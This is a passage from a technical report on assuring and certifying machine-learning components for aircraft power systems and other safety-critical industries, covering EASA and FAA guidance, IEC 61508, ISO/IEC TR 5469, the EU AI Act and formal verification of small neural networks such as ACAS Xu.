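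The next step is the safety assessment, for which EASA keeps the existing principles and adds guidance specific to machine learning. The main difference is that a learned component can give a wrong answer when nothing in it has broken. The assessment therefore has to connect the model's error rate to the aircraft's failure conditions, as Pai did for the system that detects No Entry signs. Applicants must also assess information security and ethics. Ethics matters more, for example, for a system that monitors pilots' health than for one that monitors generators.

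### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's learning assurance process has the shape of a W, two Vs side by side. The first V runs down from the requirements through data and training, then up to a verified trained model. The second runs down to the version that will execute on the aircraft's hardware, then up through that version's verification.

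Learning assurance, as EASA defines it, aims to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new data and remain robust. Requiring only a stated level of performance is a concession absent from DO-178C, because conventional software is supposed to meet its requirements every time.

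The process starts with the operational design domain (ODD), which refines the operational domain to the level of detail that the learning process needs. The ODD covers the learned constituent, which is the model and the software that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. EASA also wants developers to account for dependencies between operating parameters at the level of the whole system. For example, the outside air at an airliner's cruising altitude is never 30 °C, so a domain that allowed every combination of altitude and temperature would include conditions that don't exist.

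Once the ODD is on paper, developers can check whether the data fill it. The simplest method divides each parameter into bands and looks for empty combinations. If the airliner's ODD has 10 parameters with 5 bands each, there are

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

combinations, far too many to fill with real recordings. A common compromise is to require every pair of bands to occur together somewhere in the data. Ten parameters make 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of bands, so there are only 1,125 to find, and a single recording covers 45 of them. If voltage and ripple are among the parameters, the pair "no voltage, no ripple" comes up empty and exposes the hole in the small detector's data.

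Pairwise coverage misses faults that need three conditions at once, such as a cold generator at high load with one sensor out of action. It also can't find a parameter that nobody thought of. If contactor wear affects the readings but the ODD omits it, the data can fill the table and still be unrepresentative. Such missing parameters are largely why the MLEAP consortium had difficulty measuring completeness and representativeness directly.

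The next step is data management, in which developers collect the data, label them where the method requires it, and divide them into independent sets for training, tuning and final testing. The data form part of the specification, so a labelling mistake is in effect a mistake in the requirements. If the engineers who labelled the generator recordings disagreed about when a worn bearing becomes a failing one, the network has learned some average of their opinions, which no one approved as a requirement.

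The first V ends with training the model and verifying it. The developers choose an architecture and a training method, record what they did, and test the model on data not used in training. EASA's objective LM-04 concerns generalisation bounds, but MLEAP found these too loose to guarantee anything for deep networks. EASA concedes that some of its objectives may not be achievable with current technology.

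The second V exists because the model installed on the aircraft is rarely identical to the trained one. Engineers may store its weights with fewer digits or convert its operations to suit a particular chip. When Guzman and colleagues' detector for a Boeing 787-style network was moved to a chip, its accuracy fell from about 97% to just under 96%, so it made about a third more errors. An independent check then reviews the data and the learning again, because the later steps would not reveal a fault in either.

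### Explanations, people and leftover risk

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience. Developers, regulators and accident investigators want to know how inputs led to outputs, in as much detail as possible. Pilots want an explanation that is relevant to the current operation and arrives in time to use. The system must also record data, both to monitor its safety in service and to help investigators after an incident. The investigators of the A319 that lost its radios over France never established why the changeover button didn't work, and a learned component in the circuit would have given them another possible cause to examine.

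The human factors objectives cover how the system presents its output, how it allocates tasks, and how people and the system recover from errors. Some of these apply poorly to fast electrical control. An explanation cannot help a pilot with a decision that is over in 100 milliseconds, but telling the pilot that the busbar has changed source, and why, could prevent a wrong reaction a minute later.

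In the fourth block, EASA accepts that it may not always be possible to open the "black box" far enough to satisfy all the objectives for assurance and human factors. When it isn't, the applicant has to deal with the remaining risk in some other way, such as run-time assurance.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a different position from EASA. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Applied strictly, that would rule out most deep networks, even those with external safeguards. EASA's position looks more workable, because aircraft already contain parts that fail in ways nobody can predict individually, and designers protect against those failures from outside the part, but it relies heavily on that protection.

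### Where EASA stops

The trustworthiness analysis applies in full to every project, while the depth of the other three blocks depends on the system's authority and assurance level. EASA will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only where the learned constituent contains no item at DAL A or B. For unsupervised learning, which works without labels, the highest level it will initially accept is DAL D. Both limits exist because some of the difficult objectives have no settled means of compliance yet.

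EASA's cap at level C falls close to the point where testing stops being practical. Level C corresponds to major failure conditions, and demonstrating compliance with their failure-rate limit takes four months on 100 test rigs, compared with 34 years for hazardous conditions. EASA doesn't give this as its reason, but if the cap were one level higher, applicants at that level would have neither a recognised method nor enough time to demonstrate compliance by testing.

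In Issue 02, EASA allows no reduction of the assurance level for items within a learned constituent. ARP4754 would normally let a manufacturer pair a level A interlock with a level C switching component in a function whose failure is catastrophic. Read literally, EASA's restriction would keep a learned switching component at level A and so make it ineligible, however good the interlock. EASA says it will revisit the limitation with experience. Until then, an applicant's best course is probably to design the function so that a wrong output from the learned component has only minor or major effects.

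Issue 02 also leaves out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind most of the learned load managers and grid controllers in the research literature. It applies only to models that are frozen at approval, so it cannot be used to approve a flight controller that updates itself after a rudder jams.

### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA presents it as a response to the European Union's AI Act and as a framework for later use in other areas of aviation. The proposal turns the approach of the concept papers into detailed specifications, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. It covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

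EASA told Halldale that the proposal still sets an initial limit on how critical an AI system may be and prevents continuous learning in safety-related systems. Developers can improve a model with data from service, but they have to retrain it on the ground and introduce the new version as a controlled, documented change. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep records that an inspector can follow.

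The specifications are generic. A second NPA is to connect them to the rules for each area of aviation, including aircraft design, which would establish when an airliner manufacturer should apply them. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA would issue this second proposal in 2026. EASA's consultation list does not show it among the entries up to July 2026, and on 10 September Ryan described it as still to come. The first proposal was still a draft at that point, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments on it, six months after the consultation closed.

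The guidance has moved ahead of the rules. On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for ten weeks of comment. EASA (2026) describes it as adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules and facts) and Level 3 systems, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. For the airliner, this brings a load manager trained by trial and error and a switching component that acts alone within the scope of EASA's guidance for the first time, though guidance on how to assess such a system is still far from permission to fly it.

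EASA (2026) explains proportionality in a paper prepared for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It describes a Level 0, below the others, for AI that gathers or analyses information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. It also says that an AI tool engineers use on the ground may need no qualification of its own if people independently and fully verify its output, but does need qualification if they rely on the output unchecked in a safety-related activity. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

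### The industry standard, still in draft

Aviation regulators usually set the goal and let an industry standard describe one accepted way to reach it. For machine learning, that standard is to be ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, has been working on it since 2019. The committee intends it to fill the gap between ARP4754, which still applies to the whole system, and DO-178C, which still applies to ordinary software.

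According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, with no adaptation in service and nothing above DAL C. If the hazard assessment results in a higher level, the manufacturer can't use the standard. The limit for airborne systems matches EASA's, but for ground systems the draft allows an assurance level for air traffic software that EASA's Issue 02 excludes.

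The presentation treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. SAE International and EUROCAE also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and the acceptance of some error. A model with a known error rate is therefore correct if it meets its threshold. If the requirement for the Boeing 787-style detector had been 96% accuracy, the version in software would have been correct and the version on the chip incorrect. This approach keeps probabilities out of the software process, as aviation has always preferred, and leaves whoever sets the threshold with the hard question of how much error to accept.

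The scopes of the two documents bear unevenly on the functions a power system might want to hand over.

| Learned component | Usual kind of learning | EASA's Issue 02 | ED-324, first issue (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on labelled faults | Supervised | Up to DAL C | Up to DAL C |
| Detector trained only on unlabelled normal data | Unsupervised | DAL D | Not covered |
| Load manager or switching component trained by trial and error | Reinforcement | Not covered | Not covered |
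| Controller that adjusts itself in flight | Online | Not covered | Not covered |

The second row is unfortunate because labelled faults are scarce. Generators seldom fail, so most of the available data are normal, and a detector like the autoencoder for satellite reaction wheels avoids the shortage by learning only from normal data. A developer could argue that selecting the normal recordings is itself a form of labelling, but a regulator might not agree.

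The schedule has slipped. SAE's first ballot on the text ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to hold a second ballot in March 2026 and publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information, the worked use cases and a separate report on what reinforcement learning would require all have a target of June 2027.

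The same page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. This is mostly wrong for the frozen models that the standard covers, because their outputs are normally repeatable. The difficulty is that nobody can predict the output for every input that matters.

### The American approach

The FAA has published less guidance and leaves more to individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes learned AI (frozen models) from learning AI (models that learn online). A manufacturer can assure learned AI during design and then monitor it in service like other equipment. Each retrained version has to go through safety assurance again. Learning AI has no fixed version to qualify, so the assurance has to address the learning itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests it may require new regulations, with active monitoring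 or recurrent certification.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI. They are performance-based, so a manufacturer must show that equipment performs its intended function and that any failures are acceptably mitigated, whatever technology it uses. The supporting guidance falls short because it assumes traceability, which is lost when a component is learned. The FAA proposes extensive stress testing of the component, followed by further tests of the system and the whole aircraft to analyse failures.

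The FAA's roadmap recommends starting with functions whose failure would have minor effects and working upwards, and trying systems on experimental aircraft and small drones before airliners, but it sets no ceiling like EASA's. The FAA notes that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system that could cause loss of control. Experience gained this way is useful for learning what mistakes developers make, but much less useful for establishing failure rates, because a drone's operating conditions are unlike an airliner's.

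The two agencies also differ over how to describe these systems. EASA calls its Level 2 "human-AI teaming", and at Level 2B the human and the AI share "situation awareness", although EASA adds that the system has only a representation of the situation. The FAA rejects this language and insists that AI can perform the functions of an autopilot but cannot be a copilot, and that responsibility rests with the designer. The wording matters because a pilot who thinks of the load manager as a colleague may expect it to become slow or confused when it fails, but a network can give wrong answers quickly and consistently.

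*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published by the FAA in June 2026, calls for more change than the roadmap does. The final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, it recommends AI-specific standards and certification processes, further research on real-time monitoring and on how people interact with AI, and better methods for managing a model's uncertainty. The report and the roadmap are compatible if the regulations stay general and the new material goes into the standards. American applicants would then also be waiting for a standard like ED-324.

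### Applications and approvals so far

An applicant does not have to wait for finished rules, because regulators can write conditions for a single project. EASA does this through certification review items and the FAA through issue papers. The UK CAA takes a related approach in *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, which it justifies on the grounds that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not deal adequately with machine learning. The special condition draws on EASA's building blocks.

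EASA has tried its objectives on real and invented cases, several of which appear in Issue 02. These include visual landing guidance, with the Swiss company Daedalean; automatic taxiing, with Boeing; corrosion inspection; and the detection of damage in X-ray and ultrasonic images. None involves control of an aircraft's electrical power. EASA states that the cases apply the guidelines only partially, so they test whether developers can understand the objectives more than whether a complete application would succeed.

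In October 2024 Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI programme, said the framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Developers still tend to show systems of this modest kind. For example, one of ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September 2026 was a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options and spot uncertainties. Ryan quotes its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, as saying "the pilot remains the decision-maker", a description that would put the product at Level 1.

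The FAA's precedent is older and more safety-critical. ACAS X, the newer generation of airborne collision avoidance, replaced logic that engineers had designed scenario by scenario with what the FAA calls weighted risk models developed through machine learning. As is usual for such systems, it only advises pilots to climb or descend, and they fly the manoeuvre. How far it counts as a precedent is debatable, because computers worked out the advice in advance by optimising against a probabilistic model of encounters that engineers had written, and the aircraft carries the results as tables. An inspector can look up what the system will advise in a given situation, whereas a deep network is much harder to inspect. MLEAP's collision-avoidance network, which was meant to reproduce tables of this kind for drones, showed that much can go wrong when a network replaces them.

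Approval of systems with more authority may be many years away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or Level 3A system before 2035, or Level 3B before 2050. Such long forecasts are unreliable in a field changing this fast, and EASA has since added Level 3 to its draft guidance, but it will probably still approve systems with less authority first. A detector that lights a caption could fly under the present framework if a false or missing caption had no worse than major effects. A learned switching component that can black out the aircraft would need a higher assurance level than EASA will accept for any learned component.

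## What do other industries and the law require?

Most industries outside aviation take their rules for safety electronics from IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, such as a shutdown system that closes a valve when pressure gets too high. Process plants, machinery and railways have their own standards based on it. The current edition, which discourages AI in one row of a table, dates from 2010, before anyone proposed deep networks for this work.

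### What "not recommended" means

Table A.2 in the software part of IEC 61508 grades software design techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). Both "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration" are graded "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, as Braband and Schäbe (2020) confirm in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. At SIL 1 the standard neither recommends AI nor advises against it, as Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* points out.

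A developer may still use a software technique with this grade by giving reasons during safety planning and agreeing them with the assessor. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a guide for assessors, explains that where the same grade applies to assessors' independence, a company may depart from the advice if it records its reasons. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, therefore slightly overstates the restriction in writing that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. In practice the grade may work much like a ban, because an assessor has little to compare the developer's reasons with.

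The table below shows what the grade means in numbers, separately for functions that act on demand, typically less than once a year, and those that work continuously. The failure-free trials and hours come from applying the $3/p$ rule at the most lenient end of each level.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per demand, fewer than | Failure-free trials needed | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Failure-free hours needed | Grade for AI fault correction |
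|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Neutral |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | Not recommended |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Not recommended |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | Not recommended |

For continuous functions, the advice against AI starts at about the same failure rate as EASA's ceiling at level C, where testing stops being practical. For functions that act on demand, it starts at a much less demanding reliability target. A few hundred realistic trials could support a SIL 2 claim for a protection function that acts once a year, so the difficulty of testing can't be the reason for advising against AI there.

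*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists the design properties that, according to IEC 61508, AI may make harder to achieve: correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour, and a design that engineers can verify and test. Lundteigen gives the familiar reasons that the specification exists only as training data and that reviewers can't check a network like code, then adds two more. First, IEC 61508 restricts safety software so that it stays simple enough to verify fully. Second, a safety function must do what its specification requires every time, because a surprise during an emergency can confuse the operators and make things worse. Simplicity doesn't guarantee a complete specification, though, as the nine-number generator detector illustrates.

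### Do the two entries cover learned components?

It is debatable whether either entry applies to the components in this field. The explanatory part of IEC 61508 describes AI in surprisingly favourable terms, as an efficient way to forecast faults and support maintenance, "since the rules might be derived directly from the specifications". That description fits an expert system, a program that reasons with written rules, but not a neural network.

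Braband (Siemens Mobility) and Schäbe (the inspection company TÜV Rheinland) argue that both entries concern a control system that reacts to its own faults. A controller that rewrote or rearranged itself after a failure would be unpredictable at the worst moment. They argue that AI performing the control function itself is a feature of the system, not a reaction to a fault.

The same distinction matters for reconfiguration. A controller reconfigures itself when it moves its software from a failed processor to a healthy one, but it reconfigures the plant when it connects a busbar to another generator, as conventional protection systems have always done. If the entry on dynamic reconfiguration covers only the first case, it would not prevent a factory from using a switching component like the airliner's. The entry on AI is harder to avoid, since the component would be learned and would respond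 to faults.

Braband and Schäbe propose treating a learned component as a statistical model. Its behaviour need not be deterministic, but its error rate must be predictable, and the designer gives it a share of the permitted rate of dangerous failures. Suppose, as an illustration, that a SIL 2 function works continuously and the designer gives half of its budget to a network that decides once a second. If every wrong decision is dangerous, the network may be wrong at most

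$$\frac{0.5 \times 10^{-6}}{3600} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-10}$$

of the time, or about once in 7 billion decisions. Such a budget is realistic only if most errors are harmless or something else catches them.

Calling these errors random is also difficult to justify, because a frozen network always gives the same answer to the same input. The randomness comes from which inputs arrive, so if a cold week brings many difficult ones, the errors will cluster too. Braband and Schäbe do require training data that represent the intended environment, and they doubt that manufacturers can accumulate enough failure-free hours in service to rely on that experience. They conclude that assessors must examine the model itself, which for a deep network raises the same problem that led to the grade.

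### The third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished, but the 2010 edition applies until the new one is published. Voting on the general part closed on 13 November 2026. IEC (2026) still lists that part as in development, and the software part at the same stage. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, written before the vote, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

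The new edition of IEC 61508 replaces the general term "artificial intelligence" with three classes of software technology, based on whether existing safety standards can be applied fully (Class I), partly (Class II) or not at all (Class III). In the draft scope published by the British standards body BSI, *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the standard applies to Class I as it stands and to Class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft gives no such route for Class III. Designers can still apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs software of any class, so a neural network with no SIL of its own could run on a SIL 3 computer.

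Most of the technical work therefore lies outside the standard. In the draft software part that IEC (2025) circulated for voting, the requirements on AI only refer to external guidance. This is sensible, because a standard that lasts 16 years can't keep up with machine learning, but a developer with a Class II component then needs TS 22440, which is running behind the standard that relies on it. ISO/IEC took comments on a committee draft of the third part of TS 22440, the examples of application, until 11 April 2026. If the new edition of the standard appears first, it will provide a route for Class II components before any finished document describes that route.

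### Sorting AI by its role

The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report to help developers use AI in safety functions (ISO/IEC, 2024). It combines them with six usage levels, which describe the AI's role. The examples in the table are hypothetical and place the airliner's power system in a factory.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A switching component isolates a failed generator |
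| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but can't make its decisions automatically | A detector checks the sensor of a protection relay |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can then decide automatically | A tool generates the switching logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no such automatic decisions | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A load manager's mistakes make the protection act more often |
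| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it can't affect it | A screen shows trends in generator health |

The class and the usage level together indicate how much risk the AI brings and what the developer must do about it. Even a Class III technology is acceptable at level D with conventional risk reduction, but it has no recognised route to acceptance at level A1.

Under a 2022 draft of the report, engineers could treat a learned model as Class I if they could analyse it after training and check it against engineering knowledge. The nine-number generator detector might qualify. For Class II, developers choose the properties the component needs, such as robustness, find methods that can provide each one, and set acceptance criteria for those methods. They do this separately for three stages, roughly acquiring the data, building the model and using it. This resembles EASA's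 learning assurance, but ISO/IEC leaves far more of the choices to the developer.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) gives an example of level D. The AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators, while an independent emergency shutdown system uses conventional logic. Because the shutdown does not depend on the AI, the model can keep learning in service. Neither EASA nor the draft aviation standard would allow this in an aircraft.

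The classification holds only if the separation is real. Even if the shutdown system is independent of the AI, the AI can still influence operators. For example, someone could enter a room because the AI predicted that it was free of hydrogen. If the hazard analysis relies on people staying out, the display affects safety and level C would be more accurate. Designers have an incentive to choose D, so an assessor should examine that choice first.

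### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469 is based on a view of AI that doesn't fit adaptive control. In that view, a model contains knowledge about the application, and an algorithm queries the model, for example to make a prediction. The algorithm contains little knowledge itself, much like a software library, so engineers can check it by existing methods.

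Ladkin compares this with NASA's NF-15B, a modified fighter in which a neural network helped the pilot keep control when some control surfaces were no longer available. Its adaptive controller contains the AI, embodies the application's goals, and sends commands to the actuators, so wrong commands can directly cause an accident. Ladkin concludes that standards have not adequately addressed the safety of adaptive controllers and that TR 5469 won't change this.

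The criticism is strongest for controllers that learn in flight. With a frozen network, the weights can count as the model and the arithmetic that applies them as the algorithm, so the division in TR 5469 works well enough, even if the output is a command. When the controller keeps learning, another algorithm changes the weights. That algorithm is very different from a software library because whether the aircraft stays controllable depends on it. ISO/IEC acknowledges part of the problem, warning that continuous improvement moves a function away from the behaviour engineers tested.

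Some of Ladkin's other objections matter less. One is that TR 5469 never defines "model", but the published version defines "AI model". Another is that adaptive controllers output commands, not predictions, but the draft Ladkin quotes mentions prediction only as an example. Ladkin also points out that TR 5469 contains guidance and no requirements, but that courts may still treat such documents as evidence of good engineering practice. A manufacturer that ignores TR 5469 could therefore have to justify that decision after an accident.

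### Nuclear power, railways and road vehicles

The nuclear industry has long been conservative about software. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* describes IEC 60880, the standard for the most safety-critical software in nuclear plants, as banning AI. It also describes DO-178C, the aviation software standard, as banning AI, but that is an overstatement. The obstacle in aviation is traceability.

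In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out shared principles and creates no new requirements. The regulators regard existing safety engineering as a good starting point and want the effort to depend on how serious the consequences of a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. They see no established way to estimate the probability that an AI component will fail. Designers should therefore assume that it can fail and design the rest of the plant to tolerate the failure. For the emergency power supply of a nuclear plant, this would favour a learned component that advises on the condition of the diesel generators over one that chooses which of them feeds a busbar.

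The railway software standard, EN 50716, differs from IEC 61508 mainly in naming machine learning explicitly, so its entry on AI can't be read as covering only expert systems. For software at the lowest grade, Basic Integrity, it makes no recommendation for or against AI. The committee's planned amendment, described in *Railway Applications*, includes examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical and a clarification that the table doesn't strictly apply to support tools. These changes would make AI easier to use around a signalling system, but not in its safety functions.

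ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, did not mention AI, so it did not advise against it. Analog Devices suggested that IEC 61508's advice against AI would then apply in theory, but remarked that the industry seemed to be using AI widely anyway. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI directly. Developers derive requirements for the AI from the vehicle's safety requirements, control the data throughout its life, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must consider wrong outputs that occur when nothing in the system has broken, as EASA also requires. The approach suits an industry that already has neural networks on the road, but it relies heavily on the quality of each manufacturer's argument.

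### Guidance for industrial control

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with partner agencies in Australia and several other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The guidance covers conventional machine learning, large language models and AI agents. It is voluntary and written for the owners of critical infrastructure, who often buy AI inside a vendor's product and may not know it is there.

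The agencies ask owners to understand the risks of AI, check whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. Their firmest advice is that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these environments. A language model can produce a fluent but wrong answer, and an operator in a hurry may act on it. Predictive models trained on sensor data are better established for use near the equipment.

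The agencies advise that a plant send data out to an external AI service without giving the service a permanent connection back into the control network. A trend monitor built this way can still give bad advice, but neither the monitor nor an attacker who takes it over can open a breaker through that link. The agencies also want operators to keep the skills and procedures to run the plant without AI. This matters for any load manager that falls back on manual control, because operators who have not allocated loads by hand for five years may no longer do it well.

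### The EU AI Act

Unlike the standards and guidance above, the European Union's AI Act is binding. It places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which can include safety components. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The second part of that definition could include an optimiser not designed for safety.

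The first way an AI system can be high-risk is through product law. It is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU legislation listed in the Act's first annex, and that legislation requires an independent body to assess the product. A safety component of a product that the manufacturer may certify alone is not high-risk on this basis.

The second way is through use. The Act lists safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Its recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, describe such components as protecting the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and give the monitoring of water pressure as an example. A learned detector that protects a substation fits that description. A controller that chooses the grid's topology may not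 fit it, because the grid can't function unless someone or something makes that choice. It would be odd to exempt the component with more power over the grid from the stricter rules, but the wording makes that reading arguable.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, controlled data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It doesn't set a failure rate for these systems, so a manufacturer still needs a technical standard to know how accurate a system must be.

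Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, trains or road vehicles. For aviation, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA's proposals are part of that work. The airliner's manufacturer would therefore deal with EASA and would not need a second approval under the Act.

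The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the supporting standards were late, and amendments agreed in 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. An electricity company that installs a learned protection system today has about a year before the earlier date.

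## What can formal verification of a neural network prove?

Formal verification can prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a defined set, whereas testing only shows how it behaves on the inputs somebody tried. Verification therefore doesn't require the long test times needed when failures are rare. It works today for small networks and simple properties. It can't prove that a network is safe, because nobody can write "safe" as a formula about a network's inputs and outputs.

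The problem has a standard form. Given a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a property $P$, show that

$$P(f(x)) \text{ holds for every } x \in X$$

or find a counterexample, an input in $X$ for which $P$ fails. Usually $X$ is a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each input, and $P$ compares the outputs with each other or with a threshold. A verifier is a program that solves such problems. It is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

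### Bounds and cases

The nine-number generator detector is small enough to verify by hand (its numbers are still illustrative). From the missing fraction of the voltage, $u$, and the strength of the ripple, $r$, it computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; u + r - 0.2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; u - 2r - 0.1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

and reports a failing generator when $y$ is above 0.1. Each $h$ is the output of a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged.

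Suppose engineers want a proof that the detector recognises every generator with $u$ between 0.3 and 0.8 and $r$ between 0.2 and 0.4. The simplest method, interval bounds, pushes these ranges through the network one step at a time. The sum inside $h_1$ lies between 0.3 and 1.0, so $h_1$ does too. The sum inside $h_2$ lies between −0.6 and 0.3, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.3. The output is therefore at least

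$$0.3 - 2 \times 0.3 = -0.3$$

which is below 0.1, so the proof fails. Yet the property is true, and the lowest output anywhere in the box is 0.2. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest $h_1$, which occurs at $u = 0.3$, with the largest $h_2$, which occurs at $u = 0.8$. No generator is in both states at once. In a deep network this slack grows from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

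One remedy is to split the box into smaller boxes. Cutting the range of $u$ at 0.55, 0.675 and 0.7375 gives four boxes, and interval bounds prove the property on each. This takes little computation with two inputs, but with 400 inputs, halving every input's range once gives $2^{400}$ boxes, or about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$.

The other remedy is to consider separately the cases where a ReLU's output is zero and where it is positive. Inside this box $h_1$ is always positive, so only $h_2$ is undecided. If $h_2$ is zero, then $y = u + r - 0.2$, which is at least 0.3. If $h_2$ is positive, then $y = 5r - u$, which is at least 0.2. These two cases are enough for an exact answer. But each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 of them can give up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

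Modern verifiers need less splitting because they use tighter bounds. For an input $z$ between −0.6 and 0.3, a ReLU's output never exceeds the line $(z + 0.6)/3$. Replacing $h_2$ with this line accounts for both units depending on the same $u$ and $r$, which raises the guaranteed output from −0.3 to 0.03.

| Method | Guaranteed lowest $y$ | Proves that $y$ is above 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals on the whole box | −0.30 | No |
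| Straight line in place of $h_2$ | 0.03 | No |
| Intervals on four smaller boxes | 0.14 | Yes |
| Two exact cases for $h_2$ | 0.20 | Yes |

The best tools use branch and bound: they compute straight-line bounds, split a case or a box wherever the bounds are too loose to settle the question, and repeat. This often avoids exponential running time, but no known method always does. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems that shows why. Its designer turned random logic formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so that a counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast at deciding whether a logic formula can be satisfied, which is a famously hard problem.

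### The collision-avoidance networks

Much of this field developed around ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for drones. Its advice came from a table of scores that took up more than two gigabytes, a difficult size for certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the scores in under three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of the two aircraft and gives a score for each of five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

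The compression solved the memory problem, but the networks also produce answers between the table's entries, and nobody had checked whether those were safe. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear equations and inequalities, to networks with ReLUs. It splits a ReLU into cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. They wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks, including one that requires a network never to rate "clear of conflict" as the best advisory when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved some of the properties, found counterexamples to others and timed out on the rest. Run times ranged from seconds to days.

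Each proof covered a single advisory at a single moment. None showed that a drone following a series of advisories would avoid the intruder, or that the networks agreed with the table everywhere. The proofs also assumed that the measured positions and speeds were correct.

Progress since then has been fast. Checking four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each gives 186 problems. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 three different verifiers solved all of them, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The verifiers proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. For this application, deciding what those counterexamples mean is now harder than the mathematics. Some may be dangerous advice, and others may only show that the property is too strict.

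### What current verifiers can solve

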